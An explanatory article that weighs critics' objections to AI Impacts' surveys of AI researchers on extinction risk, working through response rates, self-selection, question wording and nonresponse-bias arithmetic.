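# Skeptics' dismissals of AI researcher surveys on catastrophic risk, and the evidence for each

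## The surveys and the objections raised against them

Since 2016 the research organisation AI Impacts, based in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers about when machines will be able to do people's work and whether the outcome will be good or bad for humanity. The series is called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Most of the public attention has gone to the researchers' estimates of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. The median estimate has been 5 percent in every published round, and 10 percent for one version of the question. Critics, some of them senior AI researchers, dismiss this finding on grounds that range from the number of people who replied to the motives of those who quote the result.

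### Who runs the surveys and who answers them

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led every round, and her co-authors on the latest published one include researchers at the University of Bonn and the University of Oxford. In these surveys, an AI researcher is someone who has recently published at a leading venue, which in machine learning usually means a conference rather than a journal. AI Impacts invited authors from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2016 and 2022. In 2023 it added three more conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research.

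Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed account of the 2022 and 2023 rounds, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025. For the 2023 round, they collected about 21,800 names from papers published the year before, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and wrote to them all. When the survey closed on 24 October, 2,778 people had answered. The 2022 round had only 738 respondents, partly because AI Impacts could write to only a random half of the eligible authors; the other half were reserved for a different survey. In 2023 each respondent could claim $50 or have it donated to charity, for a questionnaire that took an estimated 16 minutes.

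AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) took nearly all its questions from earlier rounds, which makes comparisons across the years possible. Most of the questionnaire is not about extinction. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, and rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

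AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, and Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, a post on the organisation's blog dated 31 October 2025, promised the results soon. No published results had turned up by early December 2026, so both sides still argue over the 2023 figures. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, AI Impacts asked a loosely related question about what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic, and 35 percent chose a slower one. The wording differs too much to treat the two numbers as a trend.

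### The wording of the extinction questions

Respondents met the subject twice, in two formats.

Every respondent received a question about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist at some point and divide 100 percent among five outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The answers are therefore conditional, and even a researcher who doubts that anyone will ever build such machines had to say what would follow if someone did.

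Later in the questionnaire each person received one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. All three open with "What probability do you put on" and close on the same outcome: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in what comes between, or after:

- The general version has "future AI advances causing" that outcome.
- The loss-of-control version has "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it.
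- The hundred-year version, new in 2023, repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years".

None of these three questions is conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing. They also cover more than extinction, since a future in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them would count equally. Grace lists this as a limitation of the survey, because the answers don't show how much of the 5 percent stands for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

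### Results by round

The table combines the medians in AI Impacts' *FAQ* with the 2023 shares that Grace and colleagues report.

| Question | Median 2016 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Respondents giving 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | not asked | 5% | 5% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control version | not asked | 10% | 10% | 51% |
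| Hundred-year version | not asked | not asked | 5% | 41% |

The 2023 results first appeared in a January 2024 preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). Its abstract summarizes the last column in one sentence: between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

In the same round, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent still gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good outcome.

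### Why the median and the mean differ so much

Discussions of these surveys often cite a figure about three times as large as 5 percent, which is usually the mean of the same data rather than the median. The general version of the question had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that borrowed the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, cites 14.4 percent for extinction within 100 years, which is the mean for the hundred-year version of the question, whose median was 5 percent.

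The mean is higher than the median because the answers are lopsided. If the median is 5 percent, an answer can be at most 5 points below it but as much as 95 points above. Suppose seven researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 75 percent. The median is 5 and the mean is just over 16. If the highest answer rises from 75 to 95, the mean rises to 19 and the median stays at 5.

In the actual survey, half of those who answered the general version gave 5 percent or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2 percent. The other half must therefore have averaged at least 27 percent. So a median of 5 percent is compatible with both a large group of researchers who are very worried and a large group who see almost no risk.

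Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small difference in opinion can move the median a lot. In 2023, 47 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more on the general version of the question and 51 percent did on the loss-of-control version, so the median was 5 percent on the first and 10 percent on the second. The median can also stay the same while opinion changes. For the "extremely bad" outcome, it was 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023, yet the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent and the share of respondents giving at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent.

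### "Half of AI researchers"

The surveys might have remained a specialist matter if a New York Times essay had not publicised one of their findings in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In the essay, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane after half the engineers who built it had put the chance of a crash at 10 percent, and then cited the 2022 survey. People who repeated the claim shortened it to say that half of AI researchers give a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI.

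The sentence has a basis in the data. The median answer to the loss-of-control version in 2022 was 10 percent, so half of those who answered it gave that figure or higher. But the sentence leaves out a good deal, and each omission gave critics something to object to. It describes the 162 people who answered that version simply as "AI researchers". It uses the highest of the available medians, and it omits disempowerment and mentions only extinction. The aeroplane comparison also makes the number seem like an engineering estimate, although respondents were giving their personal judgment.

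AI Impacts then repeated the survey with almost four times as many respondents and got much the same medians. The dispute intensified again in September 2026, after the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

### Six objections

Six complaints recur.

- Too few researchers replied for the results to represent the field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, took this line in April 2023, when she traced the "half of AI researchers" sentence back to the small number of answers behind it.
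- Researchers who worry about AI were keener to take part, and their enthusiasm pushed the figures up. Grace calls this "a big concern" among the survey's critics, though she does not name any of them.
- The answers are offhand, numbers that people produce because a form requires one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such a probability "a hunch with a percent sign"; her target is every published estimate of AI doom, whether it comes from one executive or from a panel of experts.
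- The questions are loaded: to ask about extinction at all is to suggest that extinction is a live possibility. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questionnaire and declined to fill it in. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective.
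- Hype or money lies behind the figures. Shendruk considers it "a safe bet" that somebody profits when AI insiders talk of extinction, because the talk draws attention away from the harm AI does today and from the question of who gets to regulate it. A variant points at the charitable funders of AI Impacts itself.
- AI researchers cannot forecast this sort of thing, and nor can anyone else. The academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Shendruk quotes, hold that people who put numbers on the risk have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" to make their hunches better than a reader's. Shendruk adds a comparison that happens to meet the New York Times essay on its own ground: the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on more than a century of safety data, and AI extinction has no record of any kind.

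### The sample, the answers and the use made of them

These objections are aimed at different things, so a reply that answers one may not answer another. Critics nonetheless often raise several at once, as though each strengthened the others.

The complaints about low response and about worried volunteers concern the sample. Critics who make them can accept that respondents understood the question and answered sincerely, but they deny that the median respondent resembles the median researcher. If they are right, the field's true median is different, probably lower, and a better survey would find it. The difference can be large when people select themselves. The audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a median of about 50 percent on a question adapted from the general version, ten times the figure for AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*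 attributes this partly to the self-selected audience, and also to a change in wording and the more than two years between the surveys.

A better sample would not fix offhand answers or loaded questions. A critic like Dietterich would object just as strongly if all 20,000 invited authors had replied. Such critics doubt that the number a person enters reflects anything the person believes, or that the person would enter the same number a week later under slightly different wording. AI Impacts varied its wording partly to measure how much wording affects the answers.

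The forecasting objection disputes the inference from "researchers think the risk is 5 percent" to "the risk is 5 percent", not the sample or the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that the median AI researcher sincerely believes in a 5 percent risk and still say that nobody should base a policy on it, because the belief may be uninformed. The objection weakens only arguments that rely on this inference, and Grace says that hers does not. In her view, the surveys matter mainly because they show that people were wrong to assume nobody working in AI was worried. She sees little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. The argument in the New York Times essay requires more than evidence of worry, because engineers' fears about a plane are a reason not to board only if the engineers know something about planes.

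The charge of hype is harder to classify because it can mean several things. It can mean that companies repeat the figure for their own ends, which is an objection to how the answers are used. It can mean that researchers inflate their estimates to make their work look important, which is an objection to the answers themselves. Or it can mean that AI Impacts shaped the survey to suit its funders, which is an objection to the survey's design, including which questions it asked and whom it invited. Each version needs different evidence, and critics do not always say which one they mean.

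## Low response rates

In an April 2023 blog post, Melanie Mitchell checked the "half of AI researchers" sentence against its data and pointed out that only 81 people had put the probability at 10 percent or higher. Sundin (2023) calculated the response rate in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, an article for the news site Warp News. AI Impacts had written to 4,271 researchers in 2022, and 162 of them, or 4 percent, answered the question about humans failing to control AI. Sundin thought it unreasonable to draw far-reaching conclusions from so few answers.

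Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, used Mitchell's count in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She called it "quite a stretch" to treat 81 people as half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members, and asked the New York Times and Time magazine for corrections.

Sundin also objected to how campaigners used the survey. Harari had written of more than 700 academics, but that is the number who answered any question. On the question that covered both good and bad outcomes, 110 of 559 respondents gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50 percent chance, while only 50 gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance. Sundin wrote that one might as well announce a 50 percent chance of paradise. He still wanted people to consider the survey, but as one data point among many.

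The 4 percent figure is a mistake. Correcting it does not resolve the broader worry that a survey most people ignored cannot represent their views.

### Where the 4 percent comes from

Sundin's arithmetic is right, but AI Impacts didn't ask all 4,271 people the question, or even all 738 who took part. To keep the questionnaire short, it gives each respondent a random selection of its questions. In 2022 one random group got the general version of the extinction question and gave 149 answers, another got the loss-of-control version and gave 162, and the rest got neither. Grace and colleagues report that more than 90 percent of the people who saw any given question answered it. So nearly all the respondents missing from the 162 were never shown the question.

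Survey researchers track response rates because people who choose not to answer may have reasons related to their opinions, which could bias the result. Random sampling leaves people out regardless of their opinions, so it doesn't cause this bias.

Sundin's method gives odd results when applied to the 2023 survey. The loss-of-control version drew 661 answers from 20,066 invited people, or 3.3 percent, so by this measure the response rate fell even though four times as many people answered. The general version drew 1,321 answers, or 6.6 percent, but its rate was twice as high because AI Impacts had assigned it to twice as many respondents.

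The critics could have known about the random assignment, because Grace (2022) had mentioned it the previous August in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, though only in a parenthesis near the end. Weiss-Blatt even wrote that a smaller share of respondents "were asked" the extinction questions, but still presented the low numbers as a defect. AI Impacts accepts some of the blame for the confusion and calls its own 2022 write-up "terse".

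According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), people who had taken part in the 2016 survey or a related one from 2019 got the same questions as before where possible, instead of a new random set. This probably did little harm, because their earlier questions were also randomly assigned.

A more serious complication is that many people quit partway through. Only 536 of the 738 respondents in 2022 (73 percent) finished the survey, and the extinction questions came late. The 162 are therefore a random subset of the people who stayed, not of everyone who started. A fair response rate for the question is between 12.5 percent, counting only finishers, and 17 percent, counting everyone who answered anything.

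AI Impacts replies to the worry about dropouts with figures from 2023, when 95 percent of respondents finished the survey. It calculates that the medians would still have been 5 percent even if every dropout that year had been among the least concerned. The 2022 results, which Mitchell and Sundin were criticising, are less robust to the same assumption. That year, 559 people answered the question about long-run outcomes. If the other 179 had all left because they saw no risk, and would have entered zero, the median for the whole group would be roughly the 190th lowest of the 559 actual answers. A quarter of those answers, about 140, were zero, so the median would still be above zero but could be below 5 percent.

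### The margin of error for 81 people out of 162

Mitchell's count does show that the sample was small, and small samples have wide margins of error. For a share p among n randomly chosen people, the 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

With 81 people out of 162, p is 0.5 and the margin is 7.7 percentage points. The true share of researchers who would give at least 10 percent could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 58 percent, and that range doesn't account for any bias from who declined to take part. If all 738 respondents had answered the question, the margin would have been 3.6 points. In 2023, with 661 answers and a share of 51 percent, the margin was 3.8 points.

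The size of the field hardly affects the margin of error. A random sample of 162 gives almost the same margin for a population of 5,000 as for one of 500,000, so Weiss-Blatt's contrast between 81 people and hundreds of thousands doesn't strengthen the argument about sample size.

The margin of error does weaken the number that campaigners chose, the median of 10 percent on the loss-of-control version of the question. That median was already strange, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, and the median for all of them together was 5 percent. AI Impacts offered noise as one explanation. With half the answers at 10 percent or above, a few different respondents could have brought the median down. The 2023 round had the same pattern, but the four-point gap between the two versions (51 percent against 47) is within the margin of error for the difference, which is just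 under five points.

A margin of error also applies only to the group from which AI Impacts drew its sample. In 2022 this was people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, and Sundin rightly objected to calling them "AI researchers" without qualification. In the wider 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the 58 percent of participants who had published at those two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample, which gives some reassurance. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, thought the survey should have been wider still. She told Scientific American that it left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on the ethics of AI. A higher response rate from the invited authors would not fix that omission.

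### How the rates compare with other surveys

The actual response rates were 17 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023, so more than four out of five invited researchers still did not take part. AI Impacts describes these rates as typical or even high for such a survey, citing a benchmark from 2003 and a comparison with a recent rival survey.

The benchmark is weak. It comes from a white paper by M. B. Hamilton, which found a median response rate of 26 percent across 199 online surveys and lower rates for longer mailing lists, about 10 percent for lists of more than 20,000 people. SuperSurvey, a seller of online survey software, published the paper as guidance for industry. The paper is more than twenty years old, response rates have fallen since then, and it did not cover academic researchers. The figure for very long lists does not apply to the 2022 survey, which went to only 4,271 people.

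O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to AI Impacts' survey questions, so in *What are AI researchers worried about?* they contrast its work with a University College London survey from the summer of 2024. AI Impacts puts its own response rate at 15 percent and University College London's at 4 percent, but the two figures measure different things. The 15 percent is the share of people with working email addresses who answered at least one question. The 4 percent is the share of all invited people whose answers the London team kept for analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, the share who started the survey.

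The table uses everyone invited as the base throughout.

| | AI Impacts 2022 | AI Impacts 2023 | University College London 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 4,271 | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Started | 738 (17.3%) | 2,778 (13.8%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Completed | 536 (12.5%) | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Analysed | varies by question | varies by question | 4,260 (4.3%) |

The 2023 percentages are a little lower than the 15 and 14 percent that AI Impacts reports for starting and finishing, because AI Impacts leaves out 1,607 addresses that failed. It also leaves out 492 people who opened the questionnaire but answered nothing. If the London team counted such people as having started, the comparable figure for AI Impacts is 16.3 percent. On either count, the share of people who started was about twice as large for AI Impacts' survey, and the share who finished was two and a half times as large.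 Comparing 15 with 4 percent exaggerates this advantage by making it look almost fourfold.

Payment and reminders probably explain much of the gap. The London team offered no payment and sent two reminders. In 2023 AI Impacts offered $50 and sent at least four reminders, after a pilot in which people offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate. Reminders alone can make a large difference. In 2022, the response rate to trial mailings rose from 8 or 9 percent before reminders to about 17 percent afterwards.

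Other surveys of AI researchers are a better comparison than Hamilton's. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors in which 524 of 2,652 people (20 percent) took part, and a 2022 survey of computational linguists that reached 327 of a target population of 6,323 (5 percent). A survey of AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues consider the more robust kind, had a response rate of 8 percent. AI Impacts is towards the upper end of this range. But a survey with a normal response rate for its field can still produce wrong results.

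### What a response rate can and cannot tell

Non-response distorts an average, or a percentage, by an amount that follows from simple arithmetic. Let r be the response rate, R the average answer among people who responded, and N the average that the others would have given. The true average for everyone invited is r × R + (1 − r) × N. The survey reports R. Subtracting the first from the second gives

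bias = (1 − r) × (R − N).

Nonresponse bias is the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the difference between respondents and non-respondents, so it is zero if either of these is zero.

Suppose a survey of AI researchers has a 15 percent response rate, and 47 percent of respondents give AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. If 47 percent of the researchers who didn't respond would have said the same, the bias is 0.85 (the share who didn't respond) × 0 (the difference between the two groups), so the 47 percent figure is exactly right for everyone the survey targeted.

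Suppose a survey has a 60 percent response rate, which most researchers would be glad to have. Half of the respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, but only one in ten of the nonrespondents would have. The survey's result is then 50 percent, when the true figure is 34 percent. This bias of 16 percentage points is the nonresponse rate (0.40) multiplied by the 40-point difference between the two groups.

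The response rate is still useful because it limits how wrong a survey can be. In the survey where 15 percent responded and 47 percent of them agreed, the true share could in principle be as low as 7 percent, if none of the nonrespondents agreed, or as high as 92 percent, if all of them did. If 60 percent had responded with the same result, the limits would be 28 and 68 percent. A low response rate therefore allows a much larger error, but we can't tell from the rate how large the actual error is or in which direction it goes.

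Statisticians often write the same idea in terms of each person's probability of responding. The bias is then approximately the covariance between that probability and the answer, divided by the average probability. *Against All Odds*, a study of how well random samples withstand falling response rates, cites this version to show that non-response causes no bias when the covariance is zero. For example, if busy researchers respond less often but are no more or less worried than anyone else, their absence doesn't bias the result. The formula also shows why one survey can be accurate on one question and badly off on another. People's willingness to respond may be related to their answers to the second question but not the first.

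### What survey researchers have found

In 2008, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva tested whether surveys with lower response rates are more biased. They collected 59 studies in which researchers had some independent information about the people who did not respond, for instance from administrative records or a later follow-up, and used it to measure the bias directly for 959 separate estimates. They found very little correlation between a survey's response rate and its bias. The National Academies later cited this result in warning against the idea that more effort to raise response rates will remove bias.

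In *Nonresponse Bias*, Brick and Tourangeau report that the same data give a correlation of −0.19 between response rate and bias across the individual estimates. Bias tended to be smaller when response rates were higher, but response rates accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in bias. Much of that variation was between different questions within the same survey. Groves, Brick and colleagues (2008) wrote in *Issues Facing the Field* that non-response rates are "poor indicators of nonresponse error".

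Later work qualifies that conclusion and gives more reason to worry about low response rates. In *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias* (2017), J. Michael Brick and Roger Tourangeau reanalyzed the 959 estimates and gave each of the 59 surveys a composite bias score. They found that some surveys were consistently more biased than others, and argued that raising the response rate can reduce a survey's bias on average. Wagner's *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017) points out that their results depended somewhat on how they built the score. Carina Cornesse and Michael Bosnjak's 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers also concluded that higher response rates are associated with less bias, and *Against All Odds* contrasts it with the older findings.

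So critics have some evidence for preferring a survey with a 60 percent response rate to one with 15 percent, but much less for dismissing the second survey because of its response rate. The 2008 data cannot fully settle the question for AI Impacts, because most of the surveys in it had response rates well above 15 percent.

In a study published in 2000, the Pew Research Center ran the same American telephone poll twice, once over five days with a 36 percent response rate and once over eight weeks with a 61 percent response rate. The results differed by about two percentage points on average. By 2012 Pew's usual response rate had dropped to 9 percent, and it compared its results with those of large government surveys that most people answer. The results agreed well on many subjects, but 55 percent of Pew's respondents said they had volunteered in the past year, compared with 27 percent in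 the government's survey. People who volunteer also seem more likely to answer polls.

Pew could adjust its sample to match the known make-up of the American population, but AI Impacts could not do the same because there is no census of AI researchers. The volunteering result still helps show how large the error can be when a survey asks about something closely tied to willingness to take part. If the true figure was 27 percent and 9 percent of people responded, then about 24 percent of non-respondents had volunteered, about 31 points fewer than among respondents.

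A much smaller gap would change AI Impacts' headline median of 5 percent. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5 percent chance. With 15 percent responding, the median for everyone invited would drop below 5 percent if fewer than 49 percent of non-respondents would have given it that chance, a gap of less than ten points. The response rate is too low to treat the 5 percent as a precise measurement of the field's opinion.

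Non-response bias would have to be much larger to overturn the finding that many researchers see a serious risk. On the general version of the question, 47 percent of respondents gave a probability of 10 percent or more. If the gap between respondents and non-respondents were as large as the one Pew found for volunteering, only 16 percent of the non-respondents would hold that view, and the share among everyone invited would be about 21 percent. For that share to fall to 10 percent, fewer than 4 percent of the non-respondents could hold the view.

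## Self-selection by worried researchers

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys suspect that researchers who fear AI were more likely to respond than researchers who find the fear silly. A commenter called lilly, who has run surveys, made this case in January 2024 under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online summary of the 2023 results. Lilly wrote that many AI researchers do not seem very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the questionnaire and would probably have answered it differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts with a response rate of roughly 10 percent, lists the same possibility among its limitations.

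The self-selection argument holds only if invited researchers could tell that the survey concerned AI risk, the worried ones were more likely to answer, and the effect was large enough to change the result.

### What invited researchers could tell

AI Impacts emailed each author individually and gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. Some evidence supports keeping an invitation vague. *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* describes a 2022 experiment in which McGregor and colleagues got a higher response rate when they did not tell people that the questions were political.

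The email still contained clues, because it named some of the organisers and their institutions and linked to earlier rounds of the survey. AI Impacts thinks the links revealed little because the linked pages do not dwell on extinction. This slightly understates what they revealed, since the page AI Impacts first published about the 2022 round lists the estimate for outcomes such as human extinction second in its summary of results. By October 2023, some recipients would also have remembered the New York Times essay or taken the survey in an earlier year.

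In 2022 Grace tested different combinations of logos and affiliations on her invitations, including the University of Oxford, its Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Both institutes were known for their work on the dangers of AI. Response rates were similar for every combination of logos. They varied more by affiliation, and were especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute, which Grace attributed to noise.

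She says this "was not a careful scientific experiment". She sent tiny batches one after another, changed other parts of the email at the same time, and concentrated on the versions that seemed to be working. Even a careful experiment on response rates would not have shown whether the changes affected who responded. If a logo attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics, the response rate would stay the same but the answers would change.

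If worried people were more likely to respond because they recognized the survey, the estimates should have risen as it became famous. AI Impacts was almost unknown in 2016, yet the median probability for an extremely bad outcome was already 5 percent. The New York Times essay appeared between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Over that period, the mean answer to the general version of the extinction question went from 15.7 to 16.2 percent, while the mean for an extremely bad long-run outcome fell. The comparison is imperfect because AI Impacts also invited researchers from more venues in 2023, but it shows no sign that publicity attracted many more worried respondents.

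In the 2023 survey, 492 researchers, about 15 percent of those who opened the questionnaire, left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third page mentions human extinction. Some may have left because of that mention, but most recipients probably had to decide whether to take part based on an email about AI progress.

### Whether the worried answered more often

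Interest in the subject probably affects who responds to a survey. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (Groves, Presser and Dipko, 2004) describes an experiment testing whether people cooperate more readily when a topic interests them, and whether payment weakens that tendency. It used five survey topics and five populations with known connections to those topics. *The presentation of a web survey nonresponse and measurement error* cites this work as evidence that interest makes people more likely to respond. If payment weakens the effect, the $50 that AI Impacts offered in 2023 should have reduced self-selection, because it gave people a reason to answer that was unrelated to their views on AI.

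Grace accepts that researchers who work on AI safety are probably overrepresented. A handful of them wrote to her to check that colleagues with similar interests had received an invitation. Keen researchers could raise the response rate among invited colleagues, but they could not bring in outsiders because AI Impacts sent private links to a fixed list of authors.

Grace and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that few unconcerned researchers stayed away because of the extinction questions. The first is the low dropout rate in 2023, when 95 percent of respondents finished. AI Impacts reasons that if these questions repelled unconcerned researchers, many would have quit on reaching them, and that since few did, few can have declined the survey to avoid them. The first inference is sound, but the second is weaker, because deleting an email takes almost no effort, whereas a person ten minutes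 into a paid survey has reasons to carry on.

The other evidence is how much thought respondents said they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent chose "a great deal", which the questionnaire illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine". Nearly everyone who works on AI safety would presumably choose that answer, so the figure is a rough ceiling on their share of respondents. Even if everyone who chose that answer had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and AI Impacts had excluded them all, 53 percent of the remaining respondents would have given it at least that high a chance, and the median would still be 5 percent.

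The 10.3 percent leaves out respondents who chose the next answer down, "a lot", which was for people who had thought enough to have their own views. The two answers together account for 1,113 respondents, or around two in five. A critic could reasonably say that people with views on the subject, not only specialists, were more inclined to answer.

#### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

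AI Impacts answers this objection better by looking separately at people who had given the subject "a little" or "very little" thought, meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as the headline median. People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9 percent on the same questions. Someone who has barely thought about a topic is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey out of concern about it, so the headline median does not depend on people who responded because they were worried.

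One table in the paper seems to show a far larger gap, with 34 percent of the people who had thought little giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, against 71 percent of those who had thought a lot. The 71 percent cannot be right, because elsewhere in the paper the second group's median for the same outcome is 5 percent. The table also shows only 41 percent of that group giving an extremely good outcome more than a 10 percent chance, although their median for that outcome was 15 percent. Someone probably swapped the 71 and the 41. If so, the shares for an extremely bad outcome are 34 percent in the first group and 41 percent in the second, on either side of the 38 percent for the whole sample.

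The result for people who had thought little excludes the enthusiasts, but it doesn't account for the researchers who never answered. Someone who has always considered AI risk too silly to think about would belong in the low-thought group, and if such people tended to delete the survey email, that group's median is too high as well.

#### Differences by sector, gender, seniority and region

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not, to see who was missing. Some groups were clearly underrepresented. The table shows each group's participation alongside its respondents' answers.

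| Group | Participation in 2023 | Answers about very bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median of 5%, the same as in academia |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme than men's, in both directions |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average | 59% gave at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents |
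| Researchers in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average | Median of 10% on the extinction questions for people with a first degree from Asia, against 5% for Europe and North America |

These gaps would not have changed the overall result much. Women made up only about a tenth of either sample. Industry researchers and academics had the same median, and including the missing researchers from Asia would, if anything, have raised the estimates. Joshua Blake, who commented on Grace's summary, wanted AI Impacts to correct for such differences by weighting the answers, but he too expected the effect on most results to be small.

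The comparison cannot rule out self-selection by opinion, because public records show where people work and how often others cite them, but not what they think about AI. Two professors of the same age at the same university can disagree completely about extinction risk, and if only one answers the survey, the comparison will not detect the difference.

#### Researchers who declined

A few people have explained why they did not take part. Thomas Dietterich refused because he thought the questions were slanted, which is a clear case of a sceptic's opinion keeping him out of the sample. Such refusals began before the AI Impacts surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's report on a survey of AI experts in 2012 and 2013, quotes a conference speaker who "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire".

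Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face also received an invitation and did not respond, but for a different reason. She told Scientific American that she generally ignores strangers who email her to ask for more work. She guessed that a survey like this one attracts people who get less email or are keen to have their voices heard, and who are therefore more junior. The citation figures support her guess about who responds. They give less support to the idea that this inflated the estimates, since 56 percent of respondents with more than 10,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, close to the share for all respondents. Years of experience made more of a difference. Among respondents who had worked in their field for 20 years or more, the share was 48 percent, so that group's median was below 5 percent.

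At least one sceptic completed the 2023 survey, and his answers are in the data. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later told Scientific American that he regretted taking part because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction.

In 2024 AI Impacts added a link that people could use to say why they were declining the survey. Out of tens of thousands of recipients, 12 used it. Two gave reasons connected with their opinions. They did not want to contribute to the consequences they expected from such research, which included campaigns to slow AI down and more attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve volunteers are far too few for an estimate, and Grace points out that the other answers are also hard to interpret, since someone who cites lack of time might have found time for a subject that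 worried them.

Some self-selection certainly happened. Safety researchers were probably keener than average to respond, and at least a few sceptics refused on principle. None of this evidence measures the size of the effect.

### How large the effect would have to be

The size can be turned into a single number: how many times as likely a worried researcher was to answer as an unworried one. Take 100 respondents, of whom 40 give at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If worried researchers were twice as likely to answer, each of the 60 unworried respondents stands for twice as many colleagues as each worried one. The 60 therefore count as 120, and the true share of worried researchers is 40 out of 160, or 25 percent. In general, if a share s of respondents is worried and the worried were k times as likely to answer, the true share is

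s / (s + k × (1 − s)).

The 40 percent is a round figure used for convenience. The table also applies the formula to two shares from the 2023 survey: the 38 percent who gave an extremely bad long-run outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and the 47 percent who answered at least 10 percent to the general version of the extinction question.

| How much likelier the worried were to answer | True share if 38% of respondents are worried | True share if 40% are | True share if 47% are |
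|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 38% | 40% | 47% |
| 1.5 times | 29% | 31% | 37% |
| 2 times | 23% | 25% | 31% |
| 3 times | 17% | 18% | 23% |

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, presented this kind of calculation to lilly in the discussion under Grace's summary. He thought a ratio of three was implausibly large and said even two would surprise him. The email had advertised a survey about progress in AI, and he saw no obvious reason why it would attract people with one opinion so much more than people with another. He argued that many things affect whether a busy person answers an email, and they cannot all have very large effects. He guessed that the ratio was about 1.5, in either direction, because the largest differences between demographic groups were roughly that size.

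This is a sensible guess, and it casts doubt on the 5 percent median. Because 57.8 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, the median for all invited researchers would fall below 5 percent if researchers that worried were only 1.37 times as likely to respond as the others. Response rates of 17 percent among the more worried researchers and 13 percent among the others would be enough. Nobody would notice a difference of that size from the outside, and it is smaller than the one Christiano thought likely.

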